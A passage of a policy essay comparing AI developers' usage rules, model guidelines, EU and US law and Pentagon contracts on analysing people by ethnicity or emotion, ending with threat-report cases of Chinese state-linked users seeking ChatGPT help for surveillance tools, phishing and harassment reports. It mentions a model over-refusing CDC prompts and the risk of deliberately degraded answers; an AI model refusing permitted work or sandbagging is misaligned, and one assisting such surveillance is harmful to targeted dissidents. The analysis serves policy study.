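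Anthropic's closest rule applies only to biometric data, from which customers may not infer race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation. A customer who infers someone's religion from their diary doesn't break this rule, but may break Anthropic's rules on tracking or discrimination.

Meta forbids Llama 3 users to infer health, demographic or other sensitive information "without rights and consents required by applicable laws". The Llama 4 version of this rule, reproduced in the software licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, also allows such inferences if users have obtained the right under applicable law. This is weak protection against a government, which can often change the law to give its police that right.

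The companies also differ on discrimination. Anthropic bans discriminatory practices based on protected attributes, including ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and caste. Microsoft bans predictive profiling that would lead to discriminatory or harmful treatment of a person or group. Meta bans discrimination in employment, credit, housing and other essential goods and services, a ban that doesn't obviously cover arrests. OpenAI has no separate rule against discrimination, but forbids customers from interfering with people's exercise of their human rights.

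An earlier text of Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* was broader and barred content with unfair or adverse impacts on people, particularly impacts related to protected characteristics. The current text lacks this line, although it still bans hatred and harassment. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update introduced no new policies and didn't change enforcement. If so, the old rule may survive in practice, but a customer who reads the current policy wouldn't know that.

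DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, moved from detailed restrictions to almost none. Its 2023 model licence prohibited military use and discrimination based on legally protected characteristics. In January 2025 it released the weights of its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows use for any purpose. A police bureau that downloads R1 and uses it to rank Uyghurs therefore does not breach the licence.

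### What triggers a rule

A rule can depend on what the customer does, who the customer is, which trait the customer wants to infer, or who is in the data. The table sorts the main rules of the five American companies by these four factors.

| Developer | Activity | Requester or purpose | Attribute inferred | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring or profiling without authorisation | Law enforcement and intelligence work needs approval | Any sensitive attribute | Children; people at work or in education |
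| Anthropic | Tracking without consent; inferring emotions | No censorship for governments; no decisions about suspects | Race, religion, politics and others, from biometric data | Children |
| Google | Tracking without consent | None | None | Children |
| Microsoft | Persistent tracking without consent | No face recognition for US police | Gender, race, religion and others | Children; people vulnerable through age, disability or hardship |
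| Meta (Llama 3) | Harassment; discrimination in essential services | None | Health, demographic and other sensitive information | Children |

None of the five lists specific ethnic or religious groups that customers may not analyse. The rules on protected attributes cover everyone who has such an attribute, so they apply to sorting people into Danes and Swedes just as they apply to sorting people into Uyghurs and Han Chinese.

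Children are the exception. OpenAI's list, for example, prohibits any material that sexualises a child but doesn't prohibit sexual fiction about adults. Here the help depends on who the material is about, and hardly anyone objects. Age is an easier basis for a rule than persecution, though, because a twelve-year-old is a child in both Munich and Kashgar, while a Uyghur's danger depends on which city she lives in.

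The other rules in the last column protect people in particular situations. OpenAI forbids customers from inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Microsoft forbids exploiting someone's age, disability or economic circumstances, but only when the aim or effect is to distort the person's behaviour in a harmful way. Neither rule would protect a Uyghur adult whose posts the police are reading.

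The rules on attributes have a gap here too. They cover a request to identify which authors are Uyghur, but the bureau already knows that from the language of the posts. It wants to know who is angry, and anger isn't among the traits Microsoft lists. The rules on surveillance and emotion are more relevant to its request.

### Exceptions

Microsoft's rule on sensitive attributes has an exception for authorities that act lawfully under judicial oversight, in "a jurisdiction that maintains a fair and independent judiciary". The same inference can therefore be acceptable for one country's police and forbidden for another's. Someone has to judge which courts are independent, but that is easier than judging whether a state is persecuting a given group, and Microsoft can do it before any persecution starts. The test would not have stopped the United States Census Bureau in 1942, because the country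 had independent courts.

Google may make exceptions to its rules for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. These exceptions could cover a historian, or the charity that wants to find distressed Uyghurs. Meta invites researchers, government agencies and others to request permission to use Llama in ways its policy prohibits, and considers each request separately.

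Anthropic's surveillance rules exempt aggregated or anonymised analysis, journalism, content moderation and analysis that people have agreed to. All these exemptions lapse if the customer uses the results for a prohibited purpose. Anthropic used to have more exceptions for police customers, covering back-office tools and some kinds of analysis, but the wording confused people. Anthropic said in its *Usage Policy Update* that its 2025 rewrite made the rules clearer without changing what they allowed.

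### The three requests under two policies

The airline, the police bureau and the charity all want authors ranked by anger. If we apply Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies literally, the bureau's request is the least acceptable, as it should be, but the results for the other two are odd.

Anthropic forbids its customers from building or supporting systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The airline infers emotions to hand out vouchers, so it breaks this rule. Anthropic presumably didn't have vouchers in mind, but the wording doesn't exempt them. To comply, the airline could ask its customers to agree to the analysis, or just count the angry reviews for each route without recording who wrote them. OpenAI's rule on emotions covers only work and education, so OpenAI would probably allow the airline's analysis, unless it considers ranking customers by mood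 to be profiling.

The bureau breaks several of Anthropic's rules, including those on tracking, on emotions and on suggesting whom the police should detain. Under OpenAI's policy, it would need approval and would also violate the ban on profiling. Neither result depends on the posts being in Uyghur, since a police force that ranked Danes by anger would break the same rules.

The charity can reasonably claim Anthropic's medical or safety exception for inferring emotions. But it also wants to monitor named people's posts without their consent, and the rule on tracking has no exception for counsellors. A journalist studying the same posts would have an explicit exemption. Under OpenAI's policy, the charity might be profiling individuals, so it would be wise to ask for permission. A small charity may not have anyone who reads usage policies, or may read them and give up on the project.

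These policies closely resemble the fourth rule in the previous section, under which the model stays neutral and the company controls its customers. They are broad enough to cover many harmless uses, and they depend on the company to enforce them sensibly.

### What OpenAI tells its models

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to generally comply when a user supplies a text and asks for a translation, summary or classification, even if the text is sensitive, and to assume that the user had the right to provide it. One exception was for users who made a harmful purpose clear, such as someone who asks for a translation of a message and says it is meant to defraud the recipient. OpenAI noted that it might use other safeguards outside the model to prevent misuse.

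Under that guidance, a model that is given a Uyghur sentence and asked for a digit should return one. If the bureau explains that it will detain the angriest writers, the model should refuse. The guidance therefore gives the bureau a reason to hide its plan, though it also lets the charity get its scores without explaining why it wants them.

The 2025 versions also listed a few severe harms that OpenAI said its models should never facilitate, including persecution and mass surveillance. This commitment is very clear, but a model can act on it only if it recognises persecution. OpenAI also told its models not to assume bad intent without strong evidence, and to treat users charitably by default.

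On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Faithfulness comes first, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and the model should normally treat instructions as the best guide to what people value. A request to score one post is clear and gives very little evidence of harm, but minimising harm should count for more when someone requests a ranked list of angry Uyghurs and their addresses, because that request gives plenty of evidence of harm.

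### What Anthropic tells its models

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies more openly on weighing harms and benefits. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, because the harm would be so great. It should help with others even if most senders mean ill, because they can't do much damage with the answer.

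This is the same reasoning as the formula in the previous section, in which the acceptable share of persecutors depended on how much harm a refusal would prevent. Anthropic's constitution gives Claude considerations to weigh rather than numbers to put into a formula. They include how likely and how severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects, and how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available. Claude should also weigh values including privacy, freedom from undue surveillance and the safety of vulnerable groups, but also access to information. Under the constitution, then, who is being analysed can affect whether Claude should help, but doesn't decide it alone.

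A few absolute prohibitions apply regardless of this weighing. They cover catastrophic acts, such as attempting to kill or disempower much of humanity or to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. A regional bureau's ranking of people who post angry messages would normally not be that severe, so Claude has to use its judgement.

Anthropic gives Claude a historical reason to be careful with such requests. People who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and ordinary employees to cooperate, some of whom could refuse. If AI does their work, that check may disappear, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as a conscientious official might. The census and registry officials described in the previous section show why refusal matters and how often such officials have cooperated.

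To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether people gained it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. These questions resemble Microsoft's test of an independent judiciary. They let Claude treat a police force with suspicion without a list of persecuting states, but only if Claude knows that it is dealing with a police force.

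Anthropic also warns Claude against needless refusal and says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. The mistakes it describes include refusing because of unlikely harms, assuming bad intent on thin evidence, and lecturing people who didn't ask for it. A model would be making this kind of mistake if it turned the charity away because its request contained the word "Uyghur".

Some of the constitution's firmest protections are for users. A business that builds a product on Claude may not use Claude against the product's users, for example by illegally discriminating against them or collecting their data without authorisation. The Uyghur posters aren't users, so their protection depends on Claude's general concern for other people.

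### Between yes and no

Anthropic tells Claude that instead of refusing, it can often do part of a task or suggest a safer way to reach the same goal. Claude must be open about doing this, and may not present a deliberately worse result as its best work. Otherwise, the charity might trust scores that the model had spoiled on purpose.

The simplest intermediate response is to ask what the scores are for. In a chat, an honest requester can answer in a sentence or two. A dishonest one can lie, but the lie gives the provider something to check and makes it harder for the requester to claim a misunderstanding later. In an automated pipeline, asking probably won't work because nobody may be reading the replies.

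Anthropic's exemption for aggregated and anonymised analysis supports the partial help described in the previous section, where the model gives regional totals without naming anyone. If someone uploads a spreadsheet of posts with their authors' names, Claude could report the totals and decline to rank the authors. That won't be enough for a charity that wants to telephone people in trouble. The model also can't limit its help to totals when it receives one post at a time, because the requester's software calculates them.

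OpenAI has trained its models to give partial answers of another kind. Its 2025 paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* argues against training a model to either comply fully or refuse depending on how harmful the request seems, because many dual-use requests look the same whether the user is honest or not. OpenAI therefore began to train on the safety of the answer instead, with higher rewards for more helpful answers as long as they stay within the safety rules. The model can then explain in general terms how something works and leave out the dangerous details. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5.

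The method works well for questions where the details make an answer dangerous, such as how to set off an explosive. It helps much less with anger scores, because a score of 3 is harmless as text and no vaguer version of it would be useful to the charity but not to the bureau.

Vetted access suits such requests better because the provider assesses the customer. OpenAI may grant a partner an exception after considering who the partner is, what it plans to do and what safeguards it has. The exception covers only that partner and use. OpenAI still keeps some limits for police and intelligence customers, including prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance, though the word "domestic" leaves open what an agency may do to foreigners. Anthropic can also adapt its restrictions for certain government customers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate.

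Only registered and approved customers can use Microsoft's "limited access" services. Anthropic has verification programmes through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards, and it names two, for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A similar programme for human rights groups and researchers could be valuable. A charity would prove its identity once instead of having to persuade the model again with every post. But vetting takes time and staff, and a police force has more of both than a charity does. An exiled Uyghur group may also not want to give an American company a list of its members.

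### Written rules and actual conduct

A published rule is a commitment that outsiders can criticise a company for breaking. Anyone who found that Anthropic had knowingly let a police force rank people by anger could cite the exact lines that forbid it, but there is no equivalent published rule for DeepSeek's R1.

The rules don't show how often the companies enforce them. Google looks for misuse with automated systems and human reviewers, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. This total combines every kind of violation, so it doesn't show whether any of those accounts belonged to people tracking a minority. Exceptions are even harder for outsiders to follow. OpenAI doesn't promise in its usage policies to publish the exceptions it grants, so someone who discovers a police force using its models may be unable to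 tell whether OpenAI approved the work or failed to notice it.

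## What laws and government contracts require

A company that supplies an AI model can make exceptions to its own usage policy, but it can't excuse a customer from obeying the law. The laws that matter for text analysis mostly bind the requester, though a few also bind the company. When the requester is a government, its contract with the company may set further limits.

### What the EU's AI Act bans

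Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break these bans have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether to fine its public bodies, such as the police.

One ban concerns *biometric categorisation*, which means sorting individuals by measurements of their bodies or behaviour. It forbids using such sorting to infer a person's race, politics, religion or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation or sex life, or whether the person belongs to a trade union. The ban exempts labelling lawfully acquired biometric data, for instance to check that a set of training photographs includes enough dark-skinned faces, and categorising such data in law enforcement.

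The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a banned system that guesses social media users' politics from their photos in order to send them political messages. The ban doesn't cover guessing their politics from what they wrote, translating their posts or scoring the posts for anger, because the meaning of a text isn't biometric data. The Act also bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The guidelines exclude sentiment analysis of written text from that ban, but a system that judged a worker's mood from the rhythm of her typing would break it.

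The ban on social scoring is more relevant to the police bureau because it isn't limited to biometric data. It covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Such a system is illegal if the score leads to bad treatment that is out of proportion to what people did, or unrelated to the setting the data came from. A European police force would probably break this rule if it averaged people's anger over months of posts and detained those with the highest scores. The charity could legally compute the same averages, since a phone call from a counsellor isn't bad treatment. Translation would matter under this rule only as a step towards the score.

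Another rule bans using AI to predict, from profiling or personality traits alone, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime, but a ranking of people by anger contains no such facts.

Whether either ban applies depends on how the requester uses the output, which can't be determined by a model that scores one post at a time. The Commission therefore expects companies that provide general-purpose systems to forbid illegal uses in their terms and to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse.

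The Act does not protect people in Kashgar. It covers AI systems that are sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and those built only for scientific research.

### Sensitive data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers far more text analysis. Article 9 forbids processing personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also forbids processing genetic data, biometric data that identifies someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Processing" means almost anything done with data, including classification, translation and sentiment analysis.

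The EU's prohibition on processing sensitive data can apply even when the requester doesn't ask about a sensitive trait. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could amount to processing data about the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, labelling someone's posts as Uyghur probably reveals their ethnic origin. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, so a classifier's inaccuracy is not a defence.

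Article 9 has ten exceptions, and the charity would have trouble with most of them. One requires explicit consent, which the people who wrote the posts haven't given. Another covers information that people have plainly made public themselves. That may cover a prayer or slogan posted openly, but hardly a guess that its author is depressed. A third lets religious, political and similar non-profit groups process data about their members and regular contacts, but not about strangers.

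Scientific, historical and statistical work has its own exception. It needs a basis in EU or national law, and researchers must protect the people in the data, for example by replacing names with codes. German law allows such research without consent if it is necessary and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people studied. A historian in Munich could use this exception to measure how fear spread through Uyghur posts, but the charity couldn't use it to decide who to phone, because that isn't research.

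Police forces in the EU follow a separate directive, which allows them to process sensitive data only when strictly necessary and prohibits profiling that discriminates against people based on that data.

### Controls on exports

The AI Act doesn't stop a European company from selling a banned system to a foreign police force, but export controls might. EU Regulation 2021/821 covers dual-use goods, meaning goods and software with both civil and military uses. These include cyber-surveillance items, which the regulation defines as items specially designed to watch people covertly through data from information and telecommunications systems.

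Even if such an item isn't on the EU's control list, the exporter needs a licence once the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers such a plan through its own checks must report it to the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

A general-purpose language model isn't specially designed for covert surveillance, so its ability to classify, translate or score text doesn't bring it under these rules. A program that intercepts messages and ranks the senders by anger might well fall under them. According to the regulation's preamble, software for purely commercial purposes, such as marketing or measuring user satisfaction, generally carries no such risk, so the airline's version could probably be exported freely. The regulation doesn't name any ethnic group, but an official deciding whether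 a sale would assist repression can hardly avoid asking whom the buyer wants to watch.

American export controls have identified specific groups at risk. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and software. In October 2019 the department added 28 Chinese organisations because of their part in repressing Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies, including the region's Public Security Bureau, and eight were companies, including iFlytek, which is known for speech recognition and translation.

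These entries were made because of who was being analysed, but the restriction applies to the requester. A listed police bureau needs a licence for a translation program as well as for a camera, even if it plans to use the program on foreign tourists.

The list has two large gaps. American export rules generally exclude published software, including open-weight models, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated the use of software on an American server as a service rather than an export. The rules would therefore stop a company from selling the bureau a packaged classifier but might not stop it from selling online access to a model.

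Companies can choose to be stricter. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But the dispute that prompted the statement was about Anthropic's own government.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

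In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms were looser than Anthropic's ordinary usage policy. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

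Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It couldn't see what the department asked its models. A monitor recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

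Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and do so for huge numbers of people. Amodei thinks such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. The same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, DW reported.

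The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. But the formal letter that followed applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

### What OpenAI agreed

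OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order, and published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". The original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", in line with a list of existing laws and orders.

Critics noticed that this might not cover the purchased records that Amodei was worried about. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the news site Axios, reported that the phrase "private information" didn't prevent the use of personal data from brokers. On 2 March OpenAI added a clause that forbids the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second clause extends the ban to commercially acquired data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within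 the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

Tech Policy Press asked how the new wording's ban on "deliberate" and "intentional" surveillance would apply to Americans whose records turn up by chance in a large dataset. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse bulk data on Americans anyway. The Transformer article *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* replied that American governments had for decades stretched the meaning of "legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programmes. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's changing explanations raised doubts about how far the company would go to please the government.

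OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. Its models run only in the cloud, where the company operates its own filters, and OpenAI engineers with security clearance work alongside the department. This is a real advantage over a contract that nobody at the company can check. But to enforce this limit, a filter has to detect when the people in the data are American. That may be obvious from a list of purchased phone locations but not from a batch of English-language posts.

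### Who should decide

The government's case is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supported the government in court. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't build its product into military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

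Pentagon officials said this was a practical worry. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had told the department in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander can't reasonably wait mid-operation for a vendor to grant one. Refusals trained into a model can also cause problems. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

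The companies argue that following the law may not be enough when the law is out of date, and that a supplier is entitled to choose what it sells. Anthropic also made the technical argument that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It said repeatedly that the Pentagon was free to use another supplier, and offered to help with the switch.

The accountability argument is stronger against a vendor's veto during an operation than against limits that both sides know before they sign, because a government that dislikes a vendor's terms can buy from someone else. The argument is also weaker in a country without free elections, or where the persecutors write the laws. In Xinjiang, for example, a contract that allows "all lawful uses" would permit almost anything the police want to do.

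### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down its models once the Pentagon had them, and that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security. She also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

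On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second law, by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to blacklist a company that wouldn't let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model would shut down and cause a military operation to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

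On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

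### Protection that stops at the border

Under both companies' limits, a model's help depends on which people are being analysed. Suppose an intelligence analyst wants a model to reconstruct people's lives from purchased phone records. If the records cover thousands of people in Virginia, this is the mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to allow, but the same work on thousands of people in Munich may count as foreign intelligence, which Amodei explicitly supports.

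Legal protection from surveillance can depend on a person's immigration status as well as their location. American surveillance law generally uses "U.S. persons" to mean citizens and permanent residents. Under that definition, OpenAI's contract protects a Uyghur in Virginia who has become a citizen, but perhaps not her cousin next door who is still waiting for asylum. It is also unclear whether a ban on "domestic" surveillance protects an American who lives in Munich.

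The GDPR applies to organisations based in the EU, whoever they analyse, and to many outside organisations that monitor people's behaviour in the EU, whatever those people's nationality. A Uyghur refugee in Munich therefore has the same rights on paper as her German neighbour. But the GDPR doesn't cover national security, so it doesn't determine what a European spy agency may do with a language model.

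Most criticism of the Pentagon deals has focused on gaps in protections for Americans. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon could use commercial models on Americans. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties groups, defended Anthropic's advocacy of limits on domestic surveillance. TechRadar reported that Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the biggest losers were ordinary people and civilians in conflict zones. But Shoker's complaint was less about nationality than about secrecy, which makes it hard to learn what military AI does to these people.

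In 2014, before these contracts existed, the United Nations Human Rights Committee told the United States that under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, its surveillance should be lawful, necessary and proportionate regardless of the nationality or location of the people it watched. The United States has long answered that the treaty binds it only towards people within its territory and jurisdiction.

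Europeans had more leverage because American companies wanted their data. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. President Biden responded in 2022 with an order that required signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate regardless of a person's nationality. It also prohibited collecting intelligence to suppress dissent or disadvantage people because of their ethnicity or religion. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the data-transfer arrangement that followed.

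An order like this protects foreigners from persecution while allowing intelligence work. An AI company could put the same rule in its contracts. Microsoft enforced a limit on behalf of foreigners in 2025, when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit. Neither Anthropic's two limits nor OpenAI's published wording includes such a rule.

Treating the two groups differently has a reasonable defence. A government has police and prisons to use against people at home and may be tempted to spy on its own opposition, but it usually has less power over people abroad. This argument is less reassuring to people in a country where American forces are fighting, or to a dissident whose own government receives American intelligence. They also can't vote in American elections, so the officials who decide what is lawful don't have to answer to them.

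## Misuse cases that AI providers have disclosed

People working for governments that American AI companies won't serve sometimes open ordinary accounts, often through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. When OpenAI or Anthropic catches such users, it bans them and describes some of the cases in public *threat reports*. These reports are rare direct evidence of what people working for a persecuting state ask a model to do.

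### A tool for finding protests

In February 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users were probably in China. According to its report, *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), the users looked up think tanks and politicians, much as they might have with a search engine. They had ChatGPT translate and analyse screenshots of English documents, some of which announced Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. They generated comments about dissident groups, notably Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. They also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and debug code for a tool that monitors social media.

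The pitches called the tool the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". It was meant to collect posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, find calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass the findings to Chinese authorities. The people analysed would therefore include anyone in Munich who posted the time and place of a Uyghur rally. The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

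OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on ChatGPT. The code most often referred to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and Ollama, a program that lets people run such models on their own computers. Meta's policy for Llama 3 bans espionage, but Meta had no account to close. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had used the code. It reported no refusals by ChatGPT.

Part of the evidence about who the users were was that they wrote in Chinese and worked during office hours in mainland China. These signs are weak by themselves, because an activist in Shanghai who translates protest announcements in her lunch break would show both. The users' sales pitches about informing embassies are stronger evidence, because such an activist wouldn't write them.

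### A warning system for Uyghur travellers

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes another banned user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities about travel by people it classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk, terms the user didn't define.

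The user asked for a general proposal, not help building the system. OpenAI doesn't mention a refusal. It couldn't confirm what technology the user had in mind or whether any government body had used such a tool.

This case gives the best support for considering who is being analysed. Many countries check passenger lists against police records, so a proposal to check for people with outstanding arrest warrants would look routine. The word "Uyghur" shows that this system would select travellers by ethnicity. A model could notice this without a list of persecuted groups, because a warning system for "high-risk Danish-related" travellers would be just as strange.

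A second user asked for promotional material and project plans for a social-media "probe", supposedly for a government client. It would scan six large platforms, including X, TikTok and YouTube, for what the user called extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The request didn't single out any group, and almost anyone who posts about religion or politics could appear in the results. Again, the user didn't run the monitoring on ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't verify that a government had used the probe.

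Other users asked about particular people. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the model withheld the answers or didn't find them.

### Polite emails and Tibetan names

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the full report behind these cases, also covers a phishing campaign, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malicious software. The targets included organisations linked to the "five poisons", a label for groups that the Chinese Communist Party considers especially threatening, among them Uyghurs, Tibetans and Falun Gong. The attackers used ChatGPT to draft short, courteous emails from invented academics and conference organisers, and to help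 with code. At least one of the ChatGPT accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which is much stronger evidence of phishing than anything in the text of the emails.

In a separate propaganda operation, users asked for lists of common Tibetan names. OpenAI had seen similar requests from people who wanted names for fake social media accounts. Novelists and expectant parents also ask for such lists, so a model that treated the word "Tibetan" as a warning sign would mostly inconvenience people who mean no harm.

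OpenAI describes many such requests as a "gray zone", because translating a text or modifying code may be innocent or abusive depending on context. It therefore uses the account-level enforcement described earlier, looking for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each exchange alone.

### Status reports from Chinese law enforcement

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT refused to help. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to an account associated with Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan was to post negative comments from fake accounts and to email complaints to politicians while posing as foreign residents.

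At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found it on X and other sites from late October, but hardly anyone had seen the posts. The YouTube videos had single-digit view counts.

In the formula from the ethical arguments above, *m* is the share of the harm that a refusal averts. Here *m* looks small, since the campaign started within about two weeks despite the refusal. But one case isn't enough to determine its value, and ChatGPT's help might have made the campaign more effective.

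The same user had ChatGPT edit many other reports on what they called "cyber special operations", mostly against Chinese dissidents and other critics of the party. The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics. Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, and posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident apparently living in the United States. According to one report, there were 300 operators in one province. According to others, operators used AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mainly with models such as DeepSeek and Qwen that they ran on their own machines.

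OpenAI found online posts that matched several of these claims, including an obituary for Jie from August 2023, but couldn't check what had happened offline. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* notes that the evidence that the agency used ChatGPT comes from a single account.

ChatGPT refused to help smear a future prime minister but edited reports about the harassment of people with much less power. A model that protected only ethnic and religious minorities would also have failed to protect these people, because they were targeted for their political opinions.

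ChatGPT's help with these reports can be defended, though. Editing a report on past harassment probably adds little harm, and OpenAI got most of its information about the operations from the reports. If ChatGPT had refused to edit the first one, the user might have taken the rest elsewhere, and the public might never have heard about the operations.

### "Key persons"

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two more groups of accounts. A user in one group asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system to monitor public opinion online. The system would collect "harmful" information from "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send risk notifications. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data but did not suggest how to collect it.

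This resembles the partial answers that OpenAI has trained its models to give. It left out the part most obviously connected with spying, but a surveillance system needs storage too. The request also didn't say who the "key persons" were, and a rule that depends on the name of a group doesn't apply when an official uses a bureaucratic phrase instead. OpenAI suspected that the users were linked to China's public security system because their vocabulary fitted it and they asked for risk assessments of protests and petitioners.

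The second group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. It asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident who also appeared in the February reports, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks. ChatGPT did help the group extract usernames, turn them into links and arrange data for spreadsheets. OpenAI doesn't say whose usernames they were, and ChatGPT may not have had that information.

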